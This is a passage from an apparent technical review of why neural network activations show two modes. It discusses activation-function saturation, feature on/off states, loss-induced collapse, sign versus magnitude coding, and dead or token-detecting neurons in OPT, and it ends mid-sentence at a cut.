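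GELU and Swish activations pile up slightly below zero because both functions have a minimum there, where the curve is flat. GELU reaches its minimum at a pre-activation of about −0.75. If the pre-activations follow a standard Gaussian, about 13% of the activations land within 0.01 of the minimum value. A peak there therefore comes from the function's shape. In a gated neuron, multiplying by the input value v spreads these activations out again.

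### Saturation in trained networks

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) plotted activations to find out why deep networks were hard to train. Their networks had up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. Most of the plots come from networks trained to name the one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses) in a small image.

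In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the last hidden layer saturated almost immediately, but only at 0. It began to recover after about 100 epochs (rounds of training), while a network with five hidden layers never did. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the last hidden layer has nothing useful to pass on at first because the early layers still have random weights. The output layer does better by relying on its own biases, so training pushes the last hidden layer's activations towards 0. The sigmoid curve is flat near an output of 0, so changes to the weights have almost no effect there and learning stalls, whereas tanh is steepest at 0, so the same push does little harm.

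The tanh networks saturated in a different order, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. By the end of training, the modes of the activation distributions were mostly at −1 and 1 or around 0. Glorot and Bengio also tried softsign, z / (1 + |z|), which levels off more slowly than tanh, and found many activations between 0.6 and 0.8 in magnitude, on both sides of zero.

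Softsign can produce such peaks by itself. By the same calculation as for the sigmoid, zero-mean Gaussian pre-activations of any variance σ² give two peaks after softsign, located where the pre-activation is ±(√(1 + 8σ²) − 1)/2. Peaks at activations of ±0.6 correspond to a variance of about 1.9, and peaks at ±0.8 to a variance of 10. The observed peaks are therefore compatible with bell-shaped pre-activations.

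These histograms pool all neurons in a layer over 300 test images, so they do not show whether individual neurons had two modes. Peaks at the ends were not a sign of successful learning either. With five hidden layers, the tanh network misclassified 27% of the shape images and the softsign network 16%. With different starting weights, the tanh network's error also fell to 16%.

Later experiments confirm that the sigmoid does not always produce two peaks. In *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) trained 30 networks of each of several types. In ordinary fully connected networks, sigmoid activations gathered near 0 and 1. In recurrent networks, which read an image piece by piece, many were also between 0.4 and 0.6. In autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, sigmoid activations on colour photographs were spread evenly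 over the whole range. Inputs to the sigmoid from a single Gaussian with a variance of about 2.5 would give much the same result, since the density of the outputs would vary by only about 7% between 0.05 and 0.95. However, the paper's plots also pool many neurons.

The earlier study *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* suggests that the sigmoid may have an inherent bias towards two modes. This may not be the whole explanation, because the study also found bimodal pre-activations from the fourth layer onwards in sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits. A layer's activation function cannot directly cause two modes in its pre-activations, since it is applied after they are computed. The modes must come from the layer's inputs, from its learned parameters or from combining neurons with different averages in one distribution.

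### Detecting something that is present or absent

Suppose a neuron responds to a feature, such as glasses in a photograph of a face. A simple model of its pre-activation is

z = a + d · s + e

Here s is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, a is the average pre-activation without the feature, and d is the shift that the feature causes. The last term, e, is Gaussian variation from everything else in the image, with standard deviation σ. If half the images contain the feature, the distribution of pre-activations has two peaks when d is more than 2σ.

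The neuron's pre-activation can have two peaks even if none of its inputs do. Suppose the neuron has 100 inputs with equal weights, and the feature raises each by 0.3 standard deviations, which is far too little to give any single input two peaks. Summed over all the inputs, the shifts add up to 30 times the standard deviation of one input. Independent variation adds up to only 10 times that standard deviation, because it grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The pre-activation therefore shifts by three of its own standard deviations, which is enough for two peaks.

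The bias determines where the off state ends. If it places zero halfway between the two averages, a ReLU neuron with d = 3σ is active on 93% of images with the feature and 7% of those without it. Half of all its activations are zero and the others form a hump around 1.5σ, a combination that a single Gaussian cannot produce.

The best-known example of such on and off states comes from DeepID2+, a face recognition network that Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) trained on about 290,000 images of 12,000 people in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*. On average, the 512 neurons in its top hidden layer were active on 26,565 of 46,594 validation images (57%), with a standard deviation of 5,754 images between neurons. Most firing rates were therefore between about 45% and 70%. The working threshold of 0.9 for "dominant" is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average,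 so the layer does not divide into dominant and recessive neurons over the full set of images.

Sun and colleagues looked at the five people with the most photographs in a standard test set, none of whom appeared in the network's training data. For each person, some neurons were active on nearly all of that person's photographs, and others were at or near zero on nearly all of them. The same neuron could be on for George Bush and off for Colin Powell. For some people, the best single neuron distinguished their photographs from everyone else's with about 97% accuracy, after correcting for the unequal numbers of photographs.

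When Sun and colleagues covered part of a face, the average pattern of activity stayed largely the same until much of the face was hidden. This suggests that a neuron's on or off state depends more on who is in the picture than on any small group of pixels.

A neuron that is on for half of all photographs probably responds to something many people share, since it can't be a detector for one person. Sun and colleagues found neurons that were consistently on or off for men, for children, for bald people and for several ethnic groups, although they had never trained the network to recognise these attributes. Neurons were less selective for vaguer categories, such as "youth" or brown hair.

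The plots of clear on and off states show only the neurons that best separated each person from the rest. For neurons in the middle of the ranking, activations for the chosen person overlapped heavily with those for other people. In the histograms over all images, about half of each neuron's activations are at or near zero and the other half are higher, but a Gaussian centred close to zero would also produce this split after ReLU. Sorting the photographs by person separates the two levels, which is stronger evidence for a learned on/off state.

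Part of the separation may come from how Sun and colleagues trained the network. Besides training it to identify people, they penalised differences between its activations for two photographs of the same person, and activations for different people that were too close together. The first penalty reduces σ within each person and the second increases the gaps between people, which both make two peaks more likely.

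### Two values from the training loss

In an extreme case, the training loss can force every neuron in a layer to take one of two values. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, produced this effect in image classifiers by adding a layer just before the output and penalizing its activations. Saturation cannot be the cause, because the layer is linear and its activations equal its pre-activations.

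If h is the list of the layer's activations for one image, the loss is

L = cross-entropy + γ‖h‖²

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers, and is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The L2 penalty, ‖h‖², is the sum of the squared activations, and γ sets its strength. Once the network can separate the classes, the two terms pull in opposite directions:

1. Cross-entropy pushes h away from zero, in the direction that favours the correct class, because larger activations make the network more confident. The push weakens with distance, since a network that is already nearly certain has little to gain.
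2. The penalty pulls h towards zero with a force of 2γ‖h‖, which grows with distance.
3. The forces balance at some distance R from zero. An image further out moves in, and one closer in moves out.
4. Raising γ leaves less room around R. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli estimate that the spread in distance shrinks in proportion to 1/γ.
5. Images of the same class also end up in the same direction from zero, because any other direction would raise the cross-entropy. With the same distance and direction, they converge on a single point.

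Suppose a layer has one neuron and two classes, with output weights of 10 for the first class and −10 for the second. For an image of the first class, the forces balance at the activation h where 10 / (1 + e²⁰ʰ) = γh, which gives h = 0.196 for γ = 1 and h = 0.034 for γ = 100. Whatever their starting activations, all images of the first class move to the balance point for the given γ, and all images of the second class move to its negative.

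With more classes, the argument explains why each class has its own point, but not why each neuron has only two values. Ten classes could give a neuron ten different activations. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli found that the neurons instead had two values, at about equal distances on either side of zero, with several classes sharing each value. They suggest, without proof, that when the penalty squeezes all the classes into a tiny space, putting them in two opposite groups along each dimension keeps them as far apart as possible.

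To measure the effect, they fitted two Gaussians to each neuron's activations over the whole training set and divided the distance between the two means by the average of their standard deviations. They compared the result with a similar network with the same linear layer but no penalty. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-100, with penalty | CIFAR-100, without |
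|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between means | 19.8 | 2.2 | 31.8 | 1.3 |
| Smallest distance for any neuron | 11.5 | 0.4 | 26.4 | 0.5 |
| Test accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% | 78.0% | 76.8% |

With the penalty, even the least separated neuron had a separation far above the limit of two standard deviations. Without it, the average separation was close to that limit on CIFAR-10 and well below it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was similar in both cases, so a network can do this task about equally well with or without two-valued neurons.

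Sbailò and Ghiringhelli made the penalty very strong, raising γ by 5% per epoch from 0.01 to a million, which takes about 378 of the 800 epochs. Ordinary training has no such term, so the penalty is unlikely to explain two modes in most networks. Its exact form may matter less, since *Emergence of Latent Binary Encoding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2023) also reports two values with a penalty that grows exponentially with the squared activations.

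Ordinary training can produce a weaker effect of the same type, called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's activations for images of the same class tend to cluster around their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2025) show in a simplified model that neural collapse across several layers is generally not the best solution for cross-entropy loss. They argue that it is common because there are more ways for training to reach it than to reach the alternatives. But neural collapse alone does not limit a neuron to two states, because it gives one cluster per class and the neuron's average activation can be different for each.

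Even the two-valued neurons do not fit the labels "dominant" and "recessive". Their two values are equally far from zero, so neither is an off state, and all the neurons in the layer behave the same way.

### Telling the causes apart

Four checks can help to separate the causes. The table gives the expected result when only one of them is at work.

| Check | Activation function | Present-or-absent feature | Extra loss term |
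|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the pre-activations | One peak | Two peaks | Two peaks |
| Sort the inputs by feature or class | Two peaks in each group | One peak in each group | One peak in each class |
| Use random weights, scaled to give the same mean and variance | Two peaks | One peak | One peak |
| Retrain without the extra term | Two peaks | Two peaks | One peak |

A neuron may have learned a feature even if a plot of its pre-activations, the easiest check, has a single peak. Suppose half of the inputs contain a feature that shifts the pre-activation by 1.5 standard deviations, and the variance within each half is 1.5. This shift is too small to give the pre-activations two peaks. After the sigmoid, each half still has one peak on its own, but the combined distribution has two, which the feature and the sigmoid produce only together.

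Sorting the inputs requires guessing what the neuron detects. With enough candidate features, one will seem to separate the two levels by chance, so the feature should be tested on inputs other than those that suggested it. Haider and colleagues did this check by sorting texts by category.

Training usually changes the size of a network's weights as well as their pattern, so an untrained network's pre-activations need rescaling before they are compared with a trained network's. The random starting weights that Glorot and Bengio describe as standard give a pre-activation variance of about 1/3 in the first layer, for centred inputs with a variance of 1. This is too low for two peaks with either sigmoid or tanh. If larger weights after training raise the variance above the threshold, a second peak appears whether or not the neuron has learned a feature.

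Other starting weights can create two peaks before training. Glorot and Bengio's improved scheme triples the variance of the weights when all layers are the same size. For the same inputs, the first layer's pre-activations then have a variance of about 1, and tanh gives peaks near ±0.96. The second layer's pre-activations have a variance of only about 0.39, so its activations would still have one peak.

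An even simpler control, which needs no second network, is to draw random numbers from a Gaussian with the neuron's measured mean and variance, apply the activation function to them, and compare their histogram with that of the neuron's activations. If the histograms match, the activation function is enough to explain the two modes.

The data can also produce two modes in an untrained network. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* points out that the pixels in the handwritten-digit images are mostly black or white. A neuron with one large random weight could therefore have two levels because the pixel it weights has two. Testing the same random network on inputs whose values have a single peak would show whether the data is the cause.

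La Malfa and colleagues compared trained and untrained recurrent networks. After training, the pre-activations were strongest for one region near the centre of the image, while untrained networks showed no such preference. This is evidence that training made the neurons respond to specific parts of the input, but they did not test for two modes.

Retraining takes the most computation of these checks but gives the clearest answer about the loss, as it did for the networks trained without the L2 penalty. For DeepID2+, it would mean training the network only to identify people, without the penalties on pairs of photographs, and plotting the same histograms again. Sun and colleagues did train versions with less data, fewer neurons or less supervision of the early layers, but compared only their accuracy. It is therefore still unclear how much of the on/off pattern in DeepID2+ depends on those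 penalties.

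## Whether the on/off state is enough or the strength matters too

Suppose a neuron that detects dogs outputs 0 for an empty street, 4 for one photograph of a dog and 6 for another. The difference between 4 and 6 may be noise that later layers ignore, or it may carry information, such as how clearly the dog is visible. If it is noise, changing both activations to 5 should not make the network less accurate. Activations within each state vary a lot in most networks, but they barely vary in latent point collapse, so replacing them with one value per state would discard little information there.

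"The on/off state is enough" can mean three different things:

1. With some retraining, a network can work with two-valued activations.
2. A trained network works with two-valued activations as it is, with no change to its weights.
3. A trained network uses only the on/off state and ignores strength.

Retraining gives the weakest evidence that the on/off state is enough, because the new weights may recover the lost information from elsewhere. For example, suppose four neurons respond to the same quantity and switch on at 1, 2, 3 and 4. A value of 2.5 turns on two of them and a value of 3.5 turns on three, so the number of active neurons shows roughly how large the quantity is, even though each neuron has only two values.

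Working unchanged is stronger evidence, but a network could keep its average accuracy and still rely on strength for a few unusual inputs.

### Retraining around a two-valued layer

Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, propose a training method that assumes each neuron detects a pattern. On this view, most of what the neuron reveals about an image's class lies in whether the pattern is present. To test the assumption, they took trained image classifiers and replaced the ReLU in one layer with a function that has only two outputs:

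y = m if z ≥ m, otherwise 0

Here z is the pre-activation and m is the average of the positive pre-activations. The researchers then retrained the layers above the altered one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small fully connected network and three networks designed for images.

| Network | ReLU throughout | Two-valued late layer | Two-valued middle layer | Two-valued first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
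| Fully connected | 64.68% | 64.92% | 62.45% | 61.13% |
| AlexNet | 83.25% | 82.71% | 82.38% | 82.01% |
| Inception | 91.34% | 91.41% | 90.88% | 90.21% |
| ResNet | 93.24% | 92.67% | 92.09% | 91.99% |

The image networks lost at most 1.25 percentage points of accuracy, and the fully connected one lost up to 3.55. All four networks lost the most when the first layer was the two-valued one. The two small gains are probably noise, since the accuracy of the unmodified ResNet differs by 0.29 points between two of the paper's tables. Retraining might also have improved the original networks, in which case the true loss is somewhat larger.

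The cut-off in this test is m, not zero, so weak positive activations count as off. If the pre-activations follow a Gaussian centred on zero, the two-valued neuron is on for 21% of inputs, compared with 50% for the ReLU neuron. The test therefore separates strong activations from weak ones, which a plain on/off code would not do. It also changes only one layer at a time. The test is good evidence that later layers can learn to work with two-valued inputs, but it doesn't show how they used the original activations.

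### Reading the class from the on/off pattern

Another approach leaves the network alone and asks how much its on/off pattern reveals. Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. For each layer, they built three classifiers that differ in what they take from each neuron:

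- The on/off classifier uses the share of each class's training images that activate the neuron. If the neuron is off for a new image, it uses one minus that share.
- The continuous classifier fits a smooth curve to the neuron's pre-activations for each class, and uses the height of the curve at the new image's value.
- The combined classifier uses the curve when the neuron is on and the on/off share when it is off.

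Each classifier turns these numbers into class probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(class | neuron) = P(neuron | class) · P(class) / P(neuron)

It then multiplies the probabilities from all the neurons in the layer, as if the neurons were independent, and picks the class with the highest product. Suppose a neuron is on for 90% of shoes and 20% of shirts, and the two are equally common. When this neuron is on, the probability of a shoe is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If a second neuron with the same rates is also on, the probability rises to 95%.

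In a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on the clothing pictures, the three classifiers were almost equally accurate in the later layers and matched or slightly beat the network itself. In the first layer, the combined classifier beat the other two. Its lead over the on/off classifier suggests that strength adds information there, because the combined classifier uses exactly what a ReLU outputs. The continuous classifier is a less useful comparison because it uses pre-activations, which include the on/off state as well as negative values that ReLU discards.

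The on/off patterns explain the difference between layers. In the first two layers, nearly every test image had its own pattern. In the later layers, almost all images of a class had the same pattern, so each neuron was on for nearly all of the class or for almost none of it. The on/off state identifies the class so reliably in these layers that activation strength adds little information.

Whether the on/off state is enough depends on the size of the network. The three classifiers agreed only in networks with enough layers, and the on/off classifier did much worse when layers were narrow. Davel and colleagues also tried a sigmoid network, counting activations above 0.5 as on. The results were similar, except that the continuous classifier did slightly better in the deeper layers.

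*Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022) followed this up with decision trees, which classify an image by checking in sequence whether particular neurons are on. The next table gives results for networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on 55,000 images of digits.

| Hidden layer | Different on/off patterns | Questions in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
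|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

From the fourth layer on, the trees are about as accurate as the networks, which scored between 97.8% and 98.2%. The tree for the last layer has nine questions, the fewest that can separate ten classes.

These classifiers show that the class can be identified from the on/off pattern, but not that the network ignores strength. In one of Mouton and Davel's narrower networks, with 20 neurons per layer, four images of a 5 had the same on/off pattern in the fifth layer as 3,221 images of a 3. The network still classified every training image correctly. Its later layers receive only the fifth layer's activations, so they must have used strength to tell those 5s from the 3s. This contradicts the claim that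 the network uses only the on/off state, although strength was essential for only a few odd-looking images in this example.

### Changing the strengths without retraining

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of trained image classifiers. They write each activation as S · M, where the sign S is +1 if the pre-activation is positive and −1 otherwise, and M is the magnitude. A ReLU neuron is off when its sign is −1.

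An image can be classified by comparing only the signs of its values in the last hidden layer with those of training images. Across 540 large models of three designs, this was about as accurate as the models themselves. In shallow or narrow networks, it was clearly less accurate.

They then flipped a random 20% of the signs in every hidden layer, which reduced accuracy to about 10%, or chance for ten classes. Replacing all the magnitudes in every hidden layer with random numbers, while keeping the original signs, reduced accuracy much less. ResNets still scored 93–95%. Fully connected networks lost about 36 percentage points with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with Swish and 2 with tanh.

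The comparison favours signs. Flipping a sign changes an activation by twice its magnitude, and the error spreads through later layers. In the magnitude test, Göring and colleagues restored the correct signs at every layer, using signs recorded from a run with the original magnitudes. In a fully connected network, the output then depends only on the last hidden layer's signs and the random magnitudes. The test therefore shows that the output layer can classify inputs from signs, but not that the earlier layers could have produced those signs without using magnitudes. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network could recover the signs on its own.

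Some of the 36-point loss with ReLU may come from how the paper treats neurons that are off, and not from the missing strengths. By the paper's definition, a neuron that is off keeps its sign of −1 but gets a random magnitude, so its output changes from 0 to a negative number, which ReLU never produces. Tanh networks avoid this problem because their positive and negative activations are normally equally strong.

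A gentler change is to replace each magnitude with the neuron's average for that sign, μ. The score for a class, leaving out the bias, then splits into two sums, where w is the neuron's output weight for the class:

score = Σ w · S · μ + Σ w · S · (M − μ)

The first sum depends only on the signs, and the second is the part the signs don't capture. If each neuron slightly favours the correct class, the first sum grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If the deviations are independent, the second grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose each neuron contributes 0.1 on average, with a random deviation of 1. With 100 neurons, both sums are about 10 in size. With 10,000 neurons, the first is about 1,000 and the second about 100.

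In wide, deep fully connected networks, dropping the second sum changed the predicted class for fewer than 10% of images. This is the study's closest test of whether a network works unchanged with two-valued activations, but it applies only to the last hidden layer. The averaging argument is also limited because deviations with a common cause, such as image contrast, would not cancel.

Göring and colleagues studied only small image classifiers, and the one comparable result for a language model is less favourable. *SpikingMamba* (2025) limited Mamba2's activations to 0 or 1, and average accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. The method was crude, since activations in Mamba2's deeper layers can be far above 1. Choosing the levels separately for each neuron might reduce accuracy less.

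### Two-valued features in language models

Similar questions arise for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and for transcoders, a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. Their features are often easy to interpret only when strongly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M that fired on documentation inside Python code at higher strengths, but also fired on unrelated text at its lowest strengths.

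Quirke and colleagues tried to remove this problem by forcing every feature to be 0 or 1. To measure interpretability, they had another language model, Llama 3.1, write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples. The model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. They scored these judgments with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

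Binary transcoders scored as well as or better than ordinary ones in every layer tested when all features counted equally. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired, the ordinary transcoders scored slightly better. The binary transcoders had a few hard-to-interpret features that fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens. No feature in the ordinary transcoder they compared fired on more than 10% of tokens.

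A few features that fire often can dominate an average weighted by firing frequency. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.5 and fires on half of them. The simple average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. Their results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The reversal may also depend on the model. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary transcoders still scored higher after weighting (0.80 against 0.66), though this comes from a single training run.

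The binary versions also harmed the language model's predictions more when their output replaced the layer's own. Some loss is expected, because the same number of active features can convey less if each has only one strength. The larger loss still suggests that the strengths contain information that helps the model predict text. This evidence about neurons is indirect, because a second network learns the features.

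Discarding strength can cause practical problems as well. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also trains two-valued features, but its method for interpreting them needs a strength for each one, so it has to estimate the strengths from how much information each active feature carries.

### Information in the magnitudes

A follow-up to the late-2024 forum study of pooled activations used the same models and sentences to test whether the values carry information regardless of their position in the running state. For every combination of subject and style or language, the author estimated the distribution of values in each layer from 80% of the sentences, then assigned each remaining sentence to the combination that made its values most likely.

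F1 scores were very high for Japanese and moderately high for Spanish and text in capitals. Many subjects scored between 0.2 and 0.35, while random guessing among ten subjects would give about 0.1. In four of the models, using only extreme values raised the average score by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for styles. In the two smaller Pythia models, it failed almost completely.

The sizes of the values therefore carry some information about the text, even without their positions. But the study did not compare them with an on/off code or test whether the models use this information. If a few positions produce most of the extreme values, the method also depends on position more than it appears to.

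Balogh compared on/off states with full activations for eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The first task was to predict whether a token was among the quarter that the layer processed least linearly. On/off states gave 79.2% accuracy and full activations gave 78.8%, so strength did not help. However, always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, so the test had little room to show a difference. Strength did help to predict how much the layer changed the running state. Full activations explained 36% of the variation in the size of the layer's output, while on/off states explained only 22%.

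### Step functions in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested two-valued activations throughout small parts of a language model. They trained models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark.

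For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with a loss of 0.15. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention layer (which moves information between tokens), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the running state. They then gave every node in the set a step function with two levels, ℓ and r:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

The procedure had four steps:

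1. For each node, they tried cut-offs at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from its lowest to its highest activation. The average activations below and above the cut-off gave ℓ and r.
2. They kept the pair of levels that harmed performance least.
3. During further training, they gradually changed each node's function from one that leaves activations as they are to the step function. A setting t controlled the change and fell from 1 to 0 as (1 − p)⁵, where p is the share of training completed. Halfway through, t was already down to 0.03.
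4. They measured the average task loss with every node limited to two values.

Gao and colleagues report that restricting circuits to two-valued activations often worked, though the results were very noisy. Models with more total weights generally did better when the number of nonzero weights was fixed. Models with more nonzero weights also did better at a fixed total size, even though their circuits were larger and harder to interpret. Since the procedure includes training, it shows that these circuits can adapt to two-valued activations, not that they already ignored strength. Tasks with only two possible answers may also need less information about strength than ordinary text does.

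Some nodes did not seem to fit two values. One had three levels, for tokens outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of others rose steadily through the text, which helped the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

The clearest evidence that a model uses strength comes from the task of closing lists, in which the model must close either one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention layer averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the running state. The strength of that result represents how deeply the lists are nested. A later attention layer compares it with a threshold and produces an on/off answer.

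Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 for a simple list and 0.10 for a nested one, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model, where the errors closely followed the falling activation. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may represent nesting depth in the same way.

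## Why some neurons are nearly always silent and others nearly always active

In some layers, many neurons are almost never active while others are active on nearly every input. This between-neuron bimodality is the form that most resembles a division into two kinds of neuron, but neurons that differ only in degree can also produce it.

### How a continuous spread can look like two groups

With Gaussian pre-activations of mean m and standard deviation s, a ReLU neuron is silent on a fraction Φ(−m/s) of inputs and active on the rest, so

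firing rate = Φ(m/s)

If the neuron's inputs average zero, m equals its bias. A neuron fires on 50% of inputs when m/s is 0, on 97.7% when it is 2, and on 99.997% when it is 4. Φ is nearly flat at both ends, so even large differences in m/s barely change the firing rate there.

Now suppose the ratio r = m/s varies across the layer's neurons as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Dividing the density of r by the slope of Φ gives the density of the firing rate f:

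p(f) = (1/τ) · exp((r²/2)(1 − 1/τ²)), where r = Φ⁻¹(f) is the ratio that gives the firing rate f

If τ is 1, the exponent is 0 and every firing rate is equally common. If τ is below 1, the density has a single hump, with its peak at f = 0.5. If τ is above 1, the density rises towards both ends, so firing rates cluster near 0 and 1.

| Spread of the ratio (τ) | Shape of the firing rates | Below 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
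|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One hump | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1 | Flat | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | Peaks at both ends | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| 3 | Peaks at both ends | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With τ = 2, just over half of the neurons are dominant or recessive by the working definitions, although the distribution of the ratios has one peak and no gap. The two groups can differ in size. If the average ratio is −1 instead of 0, 44% of the neurons are recessive and 13% are dominant.

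A simple way to check whether the neurons form separate groups is to convert each firing rate back into a ratio with Φ⁻¹ and plot the distribution of the ratios. One peak suggests that the neurons differ by degree, while two peaks are better evidence of separate groups. Neurons that fire on every input or on none have no finite ratio and need to be counted separately. In the face recognition network DeepID2+, firing rates mostly lie between 45% and 70%, so the ratios have a spread of only about 0.3.

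The spread can exceed 1 without training. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so their averages are positive. Random weights turn those averages into a different offset for each neuron in the next layer. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) compares these offsets in simulated untrained networks. As the dataset grows, the offsets shrink towards zero in a linear network but keep the same spread in a ReLU network.

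In deeper layers the offsets become larger relative to the variation between inputs. For a very wide network with random weights, no biases and unrelated inputs, the standard formula is

c′ = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)) / π

c is the correlation between a layer's pre-activations for two different inputs, and c′ is the same correlation one layer later. The spread of the ratio is τ = √(c / (1 − c)). If c starts at 0, τ is 0, 0.68, 0.99, 1.24 and 1.46 in the first five layers. By the fifth layer, before any training, about 19% of the neurons fire on more than 90% of inputs and another 19% fire on fewer than 10%. Normalisation and skip connections would change these figures, so the right comparison for a trained network is an untrained copy of it.

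### How a ReLU neuron dies

A dead neuron is one that never fires on any input tested. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* explains that a ReLU neuron can die during training if its pre-activation becomes negative for every input. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss L:

change in wᵢ = −η · (∂L/∂y) · φ′(z) · xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. A dead neuron therefore has a gradient of zero on every input, so gradient updates from the loss cannot change its weights or bias.

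Large steps make this more likely. The neuron from the first example has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 3, its weighted sum is at most 6 before the bias is added. If the gradient for the bias is 60 on one step, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the bias to −7. Even if the weights stay the same, the highest possible pre-activation is then −1, and the neuron is dead. With a learning rate of 0.01, the bias falls only to −1.6, and the neuron still fires when its first input is large.

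A dead neuron can become active again, because earlier layers continue to learn and can change its inputs. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that inactive ReLU neurons are common in individual training steps but rarely stay dead throughout training.

Changing the bias directly also works. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) started all biases in a small network near −1, so no neuron fired and training stalled. They then applied weight decay, a small pull towards zero at each step, only to the biases. The pull does not depend on the loss, so it raised the biases until some neurons fired and ordinary training could begin.

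Many neurons become less active during training without dying. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained two types of image network on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, neurons in layers without skip connections generally had a less than 50% chance of being active, and this chance tended to fall from the first layers to the last. Such a shift increases the number of recessive neurons but does not by itself create a second group.

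### Dead neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) contains the most detailed count of silent neurons in language models. It covers OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The OPT models use ReLU, so a neuron is active if its output is nonzero.

Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents, mathematics and code. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never fired. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their other neurons also fired less often. All the dead neurons were in the first half of each network.

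Some of these neurons might respond to something the test text did not contain. A neuron that fires on one token in a million should fire about 20 times in 20 million tokens, so a neuron with no activations either fires much less often than that or responds to a type of text that was missing. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish neurons that fire very rarely from dead ones.

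One suggested explanation is that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that a large model can have separate neurons for many of them, and those neurons are silent on all other text. Later layers deal with many more distinctions of meaning, and finer ones, so each neuron has to take part in many of them. This explains why early neurons fire rarely, but it is less clear why so many never fire at all.

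The 350M model is an exception. It has no dead neurons, and its early neurons do not show the same tendency to respond to only a few tokens. It normalises values after each attention and neuron layer, whereas the other models normalise them before. If this difference is the cause, the number of silent neurons depends on a design choice as well as on what the model has learned.

### Token detectors and positional neurons

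Many of the living neurons in OPT's early layers detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It fires at least 95% of the time when one of the tokens it detects appears.
3. The tokens that pass the second condition still account for at least 95% of its activations.

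The 66B model had 5,351 of these token detectors. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all the layers together covered more than 10,000 because different layers mostly detected different tokens.

A neuron for "weather" is silent on nearly all text, which makes it recessive by the working definition. But its rare activations are reliable and have a specific effect. For over 80% of the detectors, the output vector pointed away from the detected token, so firing reduced the running state's information about the current word. The vectors also often promoted words that could come next, such as "patterns" and "conditions" after "weather".

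Other OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text, almost regardless of what the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and firing, which is how much the position reveals about whether the neuron is on:

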